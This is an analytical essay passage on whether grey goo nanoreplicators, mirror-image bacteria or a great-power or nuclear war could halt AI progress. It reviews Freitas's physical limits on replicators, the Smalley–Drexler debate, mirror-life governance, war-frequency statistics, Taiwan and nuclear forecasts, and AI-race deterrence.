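*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast grey goo could spread. Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote it soon after Bill Joy's warning in *Wired*. He assumes a smaller, faster replicator than Drexler's, with about 70 million atoms and a copying time of 100 seconds instead of 1,000. If nothing slowed it down, a single machine could turn all the carbon in living things into copies of itself in about two hours.

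Grey goo could destroy the biosphere but not consume the rest of the planet, because the machines would lack the energy. A square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter on average, which contains as much energy as ten days of strong sunlight. Rock contains almost no energy that a machine could use. Its natural radioactivity supplies at most a few trillionths of the power that a working nanomachine would need.

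Some chemical elements would also run short. Drexler's designs for nanoscale machine parts contain 4–8% sulphur, while living things contain about 0.2%. Freitas calculates that a replicator made of such parts might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, because it would have to wait for enough sulphur. A designer could probably reduce this delay by choosing other materials.

Distance would slow an accident much more than an attack. At a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second, replicators from a single site would need about a month to spread around the world, and probably longer to cross between the hemispheres. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut the time to 40 minutes.

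Waste heat is the strictest limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 million joules, which is Drexler's estimate for designs that aren't specially made to save energy. At that rate, a tonne of replicators copying themselves every 1,000 seconds would give off 100 megawatts. Satellites already detect wildfires of that power, so people might notice the replicators if they were all in one place.

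Once replicators covered the planet, their heat would warm the surface until it radiated energy as fast as the machines and the sun supplied it. The last doubling would release the most heat. If the surface is not to get hotter than a temperature *T*, in kelvins, that doubling must take at least:

time in seconds = *H* / (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

*H* is the heat the last doubling releases, in joules. The bracketed term is the heat Earth radiates minus the sunlight it absorbs, in watts.

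Freitas's value for *H* seems too high. He uses 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 million joules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But living matter is only 23% carbon, so the finished machines would weigh less than a quarter as much as everything they had eaten, and half of them would already exist before the last doubling. Counting only the new machines gives about 6 × 10²² joules. This also fits better with Freitas's own estimate that burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules. The correction shortens his times almost ninefold:

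| Earth's surface temperature | Last doubling, by Freitas's figures | Last doubling, counting only new machines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C warmer than before | 20 months | About 2 months |
| 19 °C warmer | 4 months | About 2 weeks |
| Boiling point of water | 12 days | 1 to 2 days |

Heat would also slow the doublings just before the last one, which would add roughly as much time again.

Even the corrected times are much longer than two hours. If the machines copied themselves any faster, they would boil or burn their own food. Freitas mentions that machines efficient enough to release a thousandth as much heat could finish the last doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling anything. Nobody has designed such a machine, and he doubts that early nanotechnology would be much more efficient than natural enzymes.

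### Could anyone stop it?

Fast replicators would be hot and easy to detect, while slow ones would leave people time to respond. Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined would allow early detection. He also estimates that nature could replace 0.4% to 10% of all living matter each year, and very slow replicators would have to outpace that regrowth.

The correction weakens his argument somewhat, because two months is much less warning than 20. Global temperature would also be a poor warning sign, since the oceans take years to warm. Freitas's proposal to use infrared satellites to watch the Earth's whole surface for hot spots is more promising. He also recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life from non-biological materials, and a long-term research programme on defences.

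The main defence would be a stockpile of nanorobots that destroy replicators but cannot copy themselves. To stop the replicators from increasing, the defenders would need a total mass of at least:

mass of defenders = mass of replicators × (time to destroy one / time to copy one)

Destroying a machine usually takes less energy and time than building one, so defenders would have an advantage over replicators if they were ready in time. If a defender could find and disable a replicator in 10 seconds, and replicators took 1,000 seconds to copy themselves, the defenders would need to weigh only 1% as much as the replicators.

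Airborne replicators would leave defenders the least time to respond. Freitas imagines a "gray dust" that lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide and could block out the sun two days after its release. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect it only about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. The dust would then stop growing exponentially, because the machines would shade each other, and defenders could begin to catch up. Freitas proposes clearing the air with nanorobots carrying fine nets, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites.

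The obvious weakness of these plans is that the defences need nanotechnology about as advanced as the replicators. If a replicator escaped from the first laboratory able to build one, the stockpile would not exist yet. Freitas and Merkle later accepted that defences would take significant effort to develop, and argued that banning the research would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop them. Joy thought a worldwide shield of this kind would itself be too dangerous to use.

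Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from a much simpler machine that eats a single uniform material, such as road asphalt, tyre rubber or the insulation on electrical wiring. A replicator that ate only insulation could be a serious threat to AI progress, since it could ruin power grids and data centres without harming plant life. It would also be easier to design, because it would need to digest only one material. Regular inspection and decontamination might stop it, though much of the world's wiring is inside walls or underground.

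### The dispute between Smalley and Drexler

Freitas assumed that somebody could build a replicator. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought this was impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

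Smalley had two objections to assemblers. A chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the place where a new bond forms, so he argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger that held it and fail to come off in the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and the three that followed it. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds would hold their atoms in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

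Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things have never made steel or silicon crystals. A replicator based on enzymes and ribosomes would share the weaknesses of living things, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

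Drexler answered that his proposal was mechanical rather than biological. In a desktop factory, computers and conveyors would bring molecules together in exactly the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

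Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley objected to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes need water. The Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*, which supports Drexler, notes that researchers had been publishing evidence against this claim for almost two decades. But that evidence doesn't show that enzymes without water could build whatever Drexler needed, and the same article says that nobody knows the limits of such chemistry.

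Experiments will have to show whether mechanical positioning can produce enough different reactions to build a whole machine. An encouraging result came in the same year as the letters, when a team at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put silicon atoms back, by mechanical force alone. This was an example of what Drexler described, but with one element on one very clean surface. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the field and concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or versatile such manufacturing would be, and that still seems right.

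The dispute was also more about factories than grey goo. A factory can keep its working parts clean and dry, while a replicator in a forest would have to do the same delicate chemistry on wet leaves and soil. So even if Drexler was right about factories, free-living replicators might still be impractical.

### What do bacteria prove?

People who think grey goo is possible often point to bacteria, which are microscopic machines that copy themselves outdoors from ordinary materials. Bacteria show that self-copying machines of that size are possible. They also weaken Smalley's objection about water, since they need water and still spread.

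But bacteria have not eaten the world, because they soon run out of food or poison themselves with their waste. They also compete with each other, and single-celled predators called protists eat them. Viruses kill roughly a fifth of the bacteria in the ocean every day.

Diet is probably the most important limit. Freitas notes that the fastest bacteria can digest only certain kinds of living matter and need the right temperature and acidity. A species that ate everything would need many more kinds of enzymes, and copying the equipment to make them takes time and energy. Evolution has not produced a microbe that eats everything quickly in more than three billion years, which is fairly good evidence that such a microbe is impossible, or at least very difficult to produce, with the chemistry that life uses.

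The history of life is weaker evidence about artificial machines than about organisms. Evolution can only reach a design through intermediate forms that each survive, whereas an engineer can start from scratch with different materials. Protists and viruses are adapted to attack organisms made of familiar molecules, so they would probably have no effect on a machine made of diamond.

Bacteria have also changed the whole planet at least once. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many microbes alive at the time. But the change took many millions of years, and the survivors adapted.

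### What can laboratories build today?

Researchers have three main ways of building things at this scale, and none of them is close to a free-living replicator.

Scanning probe microscopes can move single atoms with a very sharp tip. In 1989, physicists at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2025, an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, described a quantum processor with 11 qubits (the units of a quantum computer). It had built the processor around a handful of phosphorus atoms in silicon, using the same kind of microscope to choose where the atoms went. These instruments work on a flat, extremely clean surface in a vacuum, often at very low temperatures. They are also slow. At one atom per second, building Freitas's 70-million-atom replicator would take more than two years, even if the microscope could build in three dimensions. To copy itself outdoors,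 a microscope would also have to make its own tip, motors and control electronics out of leaves and soil, which nobody knows how to do.

DNA nanorobots are much easier to make in large numbers. Researchers choose DNA sequences that fold into a particular shape, mix the strands in water and let them assemble. In 2024 a team at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden slowed tumour growth in mice using DNA nanorobots that hide a cell-killing pattern until they reach the acidic surroundings of a tumour. But these robots do one simple job and then stop. They have no source of energy except their surroundings, they cannot make new DNA, and enzymes in soil or blood break them down.

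Other systems made of DNA or RNA, a closely related molecule, can copy themselves in a limited way. In 2017 researchers at New York University made small rafts of folded DNA that doubled in number with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and got more than seven million copies in 24 cycles. Researchers there later built DNA robots that pick up pieces of DNA and join them into new robots. In both cases the researchers had to supply the prefabricated pieces, the light and the changes in temperature.

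RNA is more interesting for this purpose because it can both carry instructions and speed up reactions. In early 2026, researchers at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge described an RNA molecule only 45 letters long that can make a copy of itself and the opposite strand that serves as its template. It needs chemically prepared building blocks and ice, and only about 0.2% of the material had turned into the finished product after 72 days. The two reactions also took place separately, so the molecule does not yet sustain itself.

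The closest thing to an artificial replicator comes from biology. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome of just 473 genes into an existing bacterial cell, which then grew and divided. The cell could live only in a rich broth that supplied most of what it needed. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, describes a range from simple assemblies that cannot copy themselves to cells with full genomes. The ones that can copy themselves are much more like weakened bacteria than Drexler's machines. Simplifying a cell usually makes it more dependent on the laboratory, so these cells are less suited to life outdoors than natural ones.

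### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists take mirror bacteria, a similar hazard, much more seriously than grey goo. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that making one might cause a catastrophe.

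A mirror bacterium would escape many of the checks that stop ordinary bacteria. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), antibodies and antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses and protists that prey on bacteria might not detect it. Crops, livestock and wild animals could be as vulnerable as people.

The main reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would spread is that many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that suitable nutrients are fairly scarce, but that the bacteria might spread anyway because they lack predators. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post about the 2024 warning, says that the threat could turn out to be much smaller or not to exist, and that most of the scientists involved were sceptical at first. The geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror microbes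 could not infect people, but later signed the warning. His change of mind is some evidence that the danger is real, though nobody can safely test it directly.

Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND, says scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. The scientists who co-wrote the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make them, and some of them have given up such work. Both statements can be true, since Ireland reports that the EU, the United States and China funded mirror-life projects as recently as 2019.

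Governments and funders have responded unusually early for an organism that does not exist:

- The authors of the warning called for a moratorium on creating mirror life, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global one. Two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, say they will not pay for attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias.
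- In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for binding rules.
- In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that bars federal funding for mirror-life research. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports that no government has yet passed a law against it. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. It covers only research with federal support, though officials will look at ways to manage the risks of privately funded work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

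The hardest question for regulators is where to draw the line, because single mirror molecules may make useful medicines and cannot reproduce. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers call the risks of such molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to United Nations University's summary of their brief. Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ban on making anything that can copy itself would be one such line, and Freitas's moratorium on nanoreplicators also drew the line at self-replication.

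Mirror bacteria are a more realistic danger than grey goo because ordinary bacteria are already a working design. Somebody would have to build a mirror-image version of a bacterium rather than invent a new kind of machine. That is still very difficult, since biologists have not yet built even an ordinary cell from scratch. Mirror bacteria would not damage chips or data centres, but if they killed enough people through disease or destroyed enough crops, the companies that make and use those chips could not keep operating, and in the worst case AI progress would stop permanently.

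### Would replicators or advanced AI come first?

Grey goo can prevent advanced AI only if it comes first, which is impossible if designing a free-living replicator requires advanced AI. Even then, grey goo could interrupt later progress, such as the step from AI to superintelligence in Chalmers's argument.

Building replicators would plausibly require advanced AI. Drexler described assemblers 40 years ago, and human engineers have not built even a simple one. Freitas wrote that a replicator able to eat the biosphere could appear only after a long, deliberate effort or through experiments aimed at creating artificial life. Few people are making such an effort, and Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that manufacturers have little reason to start. Without AI, human engineers would probably also make slow progress on designing a machine with tens of millions of atoms that can digest almost anything.

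However, slow progress doesn't show that humans could never do it. Chalmers's argument from evolution applies here too. Evolution produced bacteria without any foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to build free-living replicators of some kind. The argument is less persuasive for grey goo, because evolution never produced a microbe that eats everything. But Chalmers allows centuries for AI, and over centuries engineers might well succeed at both.

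More pressingly, AI well short of human level at most tasks could still be very good at designing molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and biologists use other AI systems to design new proteins. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says that AI may lower the technical hurdles to creating mirror life by improving tools for designing genomes. Grey goo could still come first if such specialised systems could design a replicator years before any AI could do almost everything humans can.

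That gap would probably have to be long. Once a machine had been designed, somebody would have to make the parts, test them and find out why they failed, and such laboratory work takes years. AI research is also experimental, but many of its experiments run on computers in hours or days. Even if AI that replaces human researchers arrives a decade later than the 2027 date Lifland and colleagues forecast, going from today's DNA robots to a free-living replicator by then would be extraordinary.

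The chance that a free-living replicator comes before advanced AI depends on how soon AI is likely to arrive. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives and a 0.1% chance that somebody builds such a replicator. If these chances stay constant, the replicator has about a 1% chance of coming first (0.1 / 10.1). If advanced AI has only a 1% chance each year, that rises to about 9% (0.1 / 1.1). The assumed 0.1% for replicators may well be too high for the next decade. The replicator would also have to escape and spread, so the chance that grey goo prevents advanced AI is lower still.

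Anything that slowed AI but not nanotechnology would make replicators more likely to come first. A long international ban on advanced AI might do this, particularly if it allowed the specialised systems that design molecules. A nuclear war would slow both fields, because it would destroy the laboratories they need.

It is less certain whether mirror bacteria or advanced AI would come first. If mirror bacteria take 10 to 30 years to make, they could appear between 2036 and 2056. That would be after advanced AI if Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, but mirror bacteria could come first if advanced AI takes until the middle of the century. Better AI tools could also make mirror bacteria possible sooner.

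## How likely is a war on that scale?

A war that halts AI progress for decades is unlikely in any one year, but the risk adds up over time. Forecasts imply a roughly 0.05% to 0.25% chance each year that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people. Past wars suggest about a 0.6% chance each year of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. An invasion of Taiwan looks much more likely, at perhaps 4% to 5% a year, but would probably delay advanced AI rather than halt it. All these estimates are based on weak evidence, and competition over AI may be raising the real risk.

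### What past wars suggest

Most wars between states are fairly small, but a few are enormous. The two world wars account for more than three quarters of all battle deaths in such wars since 1823. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme events are rare but large enough to dominate the total. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the idea with human height, which is not heavy-tailed. If it were, and the average stayed the same, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

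Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, had already used this pattern to test whether war has declined since 1945, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018). His data cover 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. In his model, new wars begin at a constant average rate of about one every 1.9 years. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the share that reach at least *x* deaths is proportional to:

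*x*^(−0.53)

So wars with at least ten times as many deaths are only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4). A war that has already killed 100,000 soldiers would have about a 30% chance of eventually killing a million.

Clauset then asked how unusual the "long peace" since 1945 is. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which put it in the deadliest quarter of wars. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he kept the dates on which wars began and gave each war a random size from the historical list. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real peace.

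By this test, the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. If nothing has changed, there is a 43% chance per century of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

But the test could easily miss a real halving of the danger, because the rate of large wars did halve after 1939 and Clauset still could not tell the drop apart from luck. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he accepts that a model with more information, such as who fought each war and why, might detect a change sooner.

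### Is war in decline?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in violence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Great powers often went to war with each other for centuries, but they have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. Pinker credits democracy, trade, international organisations and a growing distaste for violence. He measures deaths as a share of population, which makes the decline look steeper because the world's population has grown.

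The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force when they had the opportunity, and found the rate mostly rose until the Cold War ended and then fell. He found no downward trend in how deadly wars become once they start. In his view, peaceful periods depend on particular international orders, such as the one the European powers set up after defeating Napoleon, and can end when those orders break down.

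The dispute is partly about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Spagat and van Weezel reply in *On the decline of war* that deaths per 100,000 people are the right unit for asking how likely a random person is to die in a war. When they repeated Clauset's test with that unit, the evidence for a decline became stronger, particularly once they moved the dividing line to 1950 and included civil wars.

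For AI progress, Clauset's unit seems more relevant, since a chip factory does not become safer when the world's population grows. But Pinker's point about the great powers is hard to dismiss after 73 years. Nuclear weapons may well be the main reason for the peace between them, in which case great-power wars have become rarer but potentially much worse. People have also mistaken a lull for a trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, quotes an 1857 passage in which the historian Henry Thomas Buckle observed that wars had long been growing less frequent. The First World War began less than sixty years later.

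Battle deaths are also a crude measure of how much a war would threaten AI progress. The Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers but barely affected the computer industry. A blockade of Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips with very few deaths.

### What do forecasters expect?

Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, so forecasts of another rely on judgement. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* describes existing estimates as largely intuitive and ranging from zero to certainty.

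The largest survey of experts is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In spring 2024 the researchers asked for the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. They put the question to specialists in nuclear policy, to "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and to members of the American public:

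| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters is smaller on whether China will invade Taiwan. The median expert gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030 and the median superforecaster 19%. An invasion would raise the experts' estimate of nuclear catastrophe about 2.3-fold and the superforecasters' about 1.9-fold. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of nuclear catastrophe after an invasion of roughly 12% for experts and 2% for superforecasters. So, at least over Taiwan, they disagree much more about whether a war would turn into a nuclear catastrophe than about whether it would start. (This is a rough calculation, since it rests on the answers of only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters.)

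The two groups gave similar answers about whether nuclear deterrence is fragile or robust, so part of the gap may come from how people turn similar worries into numbers.

Neither group has a track record on questions like this. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by forecasting events no more than a year or so ahead. Nuclear experts may have entered the field because they were already worried. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none came. That one result is weak evidence, but it's a reason to lean towards the superforecasters. A reasonable compromise might be 2% by 2045.

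Experts typically attributed about 15% of that risk to a war between India and Pakistan, which would probably delay advanced AI rather than halt it.

Newer surveys are gloomier, but they measure how many experts expect a war, not how likely the experts think it is. For *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), the Atlantic Council surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years, about the same as in the Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), and 22% expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon. If every respondent had put the chance of a world war at 40%, none would have expected one, because each would have thought it less likely than not.

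The public seems at least as worried. *Western countries see World War III coming* (Ross, 2026) reports a poll in which American, British, Canadian and French respondents thought a world war within five years more likely than not. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that in October a commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* put those two dangers at the top of 17 threats to health this century. The ranking compares the healthy years of life that could be lost to each threat, so an unlikely threat can still rank high.

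### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have estimated this risk since 2022, in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). In November 2025 they put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 10%, half the figure from earlier in the year. Bettors in Manifold's play-money market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* have put the chance at 32%. A smaller group of 90 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a full blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035.

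American officials also now think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). President Xi Jinping told his forces to be ready by 2027, but his anti-corruption campaign has set them back and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that once had seven. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official expects a tense 2028 if President Lai Ching-te's party wins again.

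The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) was more optimistic in March. It argued that China would not attack in 2028 either, and might be losing both the ability and the urgency to do so. The purges are good evidence about the next year or two but weak evidence about the 2030s, because Xi can appoint new generals.

To compare these forecasts, it helps to turn each into a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens if it has not happened yet. If the total chance over *T* years is *P* and the risk is constant, then:

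yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

| Event | Source | Forecast | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War | Clauset | 43% in a century | 0.6% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Williams and colleagues, experts | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
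| Invasion of Taiwan | Williams and colleagues, experts | 25% before 2030 | 5% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 19% before 2030 | 4% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Metaculus | 10% before 2028 | 5% |
| Blockade of Taiwan | Metaculus | 40% before 2030 | 12% |

The invasion figures are close to one another, but they probably overstate the risk for 2027 if the American officials are right. Clauset's figure is higher than either nuclear forecast, although his threshold of 16.6 million battle deaths is harder to reach. His model and the forecasts can both be right only if the danger has fallen by more than half since 1945.

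### Do near misses show danger or working safeguards?

Forecasters who expect wars to stay limited are relying on leaders and warning systems to work under pressure. Three incidents are central to the argument about whether they would:

- In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba after finding Soviet missiles there. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to use the torpedo until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites President Kennedy's guess that the crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war.
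- In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the satellites.
- In January 1995 Russian radar operators spotted a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had warned Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

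The political scientist Scott Sagan examined American records of such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that the arsenal had been much more accident-prone than officials believed, and that backup systems sometimes created new ways to fail. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, reviewed the best-known close calls in 2017 and concluded that few had come close to nuclear war. The Petrov and Yeltsin incidents support his view. Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the alarm, Soviet ground radar would have shown no missiles, and Yeltsin took no action when he had the briefcase.

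The yearly risk from such scares is their frequency multiplied by the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. The incidents show that the first safeguards fail fairly often, but they are much weaker evidence about the later ones. These three came about once a decade. At that rate, the superforecasters' 0.05% a year implies that at most one scare in 200 would lead to catastrophe, and the experts' 0.25% implies at most one in 40. Either seems believable for a peacetime false alarm like the one in 1995, but both look low for a crisis like Cuba, when commanders already expected an attack and leaders were deliberately taking risks.

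Crises of that second kind still happen. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated in 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, though the counteroffensive never did. In 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones, the first large-scale air fighting between two nuclear-armed states.

### Where arms control stands in late 2026

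The United States and Russia have had no treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons since New START expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement, and no negotiations are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

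The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Trump, Putin and Xi, met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. It is a modestly hopeful sign that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

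The meeting is weak evidence that war has become less likely. The three countries, along with Britain and France, endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. China and the United States last held formal arms control talks in November 2023, and China then dropped them over American arms sales to Taiwan. The median respondent to the 2024 survey thought summits between adversaries would not change the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

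### Does the AI race make war more likely?

A government might start a war because it feared a rival's AI. Suppose Chinese leaders believed that an American company would soon have AI good enough to disable China's defences. Waiting could mean permanent inferiority, so even a dangerous attack might look attractive. In simplified form, a state would attack if:

*p* × *L* > *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival's lead proves decisive, *L* is the loss if it does, and *W* is the expected cost of attacking. Against a nuclear-armed rival, *W* might be nearly as large as *L*, so leaders would have to be almost certain that the lead would prove decisive before attacking. History fits this fairly well. States have bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons.

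Sabotage would harm a state much less than open war, so its leaders could justify it with far less certainty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will try to stop the project. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Because each state knows this, none should risk the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

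An important weakness of the analogy is that this scheme requires a state to strike first, based on a guess about how close a rival is to a breakthrough, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race altogether, replied that the scheme needs earlier and clearer red lines, since a state that waits for an obvious breakthrough may act too late. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that the threats would work and warned that carrying them out could lead to escalation.

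Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects, but it is much less clear whether this would keep the peace. A cyberattack that delays a training run might not provoke retaliation, but a missile strike on an American data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf are a poor precedent, because the host countries had no nuclear weapons.

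AI could also make an ordinary crisis harder to control. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that in July an assembly of Nobel laureates at the Vatican urged governments to halt both the AI and the nuclear arms races. These concerns are plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of how much AI adds to the risk.

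### Does dependence on chips deter war?

China and the United States both need Taiwan's chips, and many people think this "silicon shield" protects the island. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that the whole supply chain is a better deterrent than Taiwan's fabs alone. China would have a reason to seize TSMC if the company could make advanced chips by itself, but its fabs depend on foreign machines, chemicals and software, so an invader would capture factories it could not run. Oil is different because a conqueror can keep pumping it, as Japan planned to when it seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies in the Second World War.

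The wider evidence that trade prevents war is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier analysis of smaller military disputes, but counted only wars, and found no effect from trade. This is a reason to be less confident in the silicon shield, though the study didn't test it directly. Pham and Scholten themselves think the total volume of trade matters little and that only goods without substitutes deter war. Wars are also so rare that a statistical study could easily miss a moderate effect.

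A more serious problem is that dependence deters war only while leaders expect to keep benefiting from it. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade can encourage war when a state expects to lose access to what it needs. American export controls already keep the best AI chips from China, and both countries are working to depend less on Taiwan.

The argument also assumes that China would attack to get the chips. If the aim were to slow American AI, China would not need to run the fabs or even capture them intact. A war that closed the fabs would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, so a Chinese government that feared losing the AI race might see America's dependence on Taiwan as a reason to attack.

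## Why can neither disaster be ruled out?

Forecasters can at least roughly estimate the yearly probability of global war, and it is too high to ignore. A grey goo accident is probably extremely unlikely, but the arguments for that conclusion could be wrong, and the chance that they contain a mistake is much larger than one in a billion.

### Three meanings of "cannot be ruled out"

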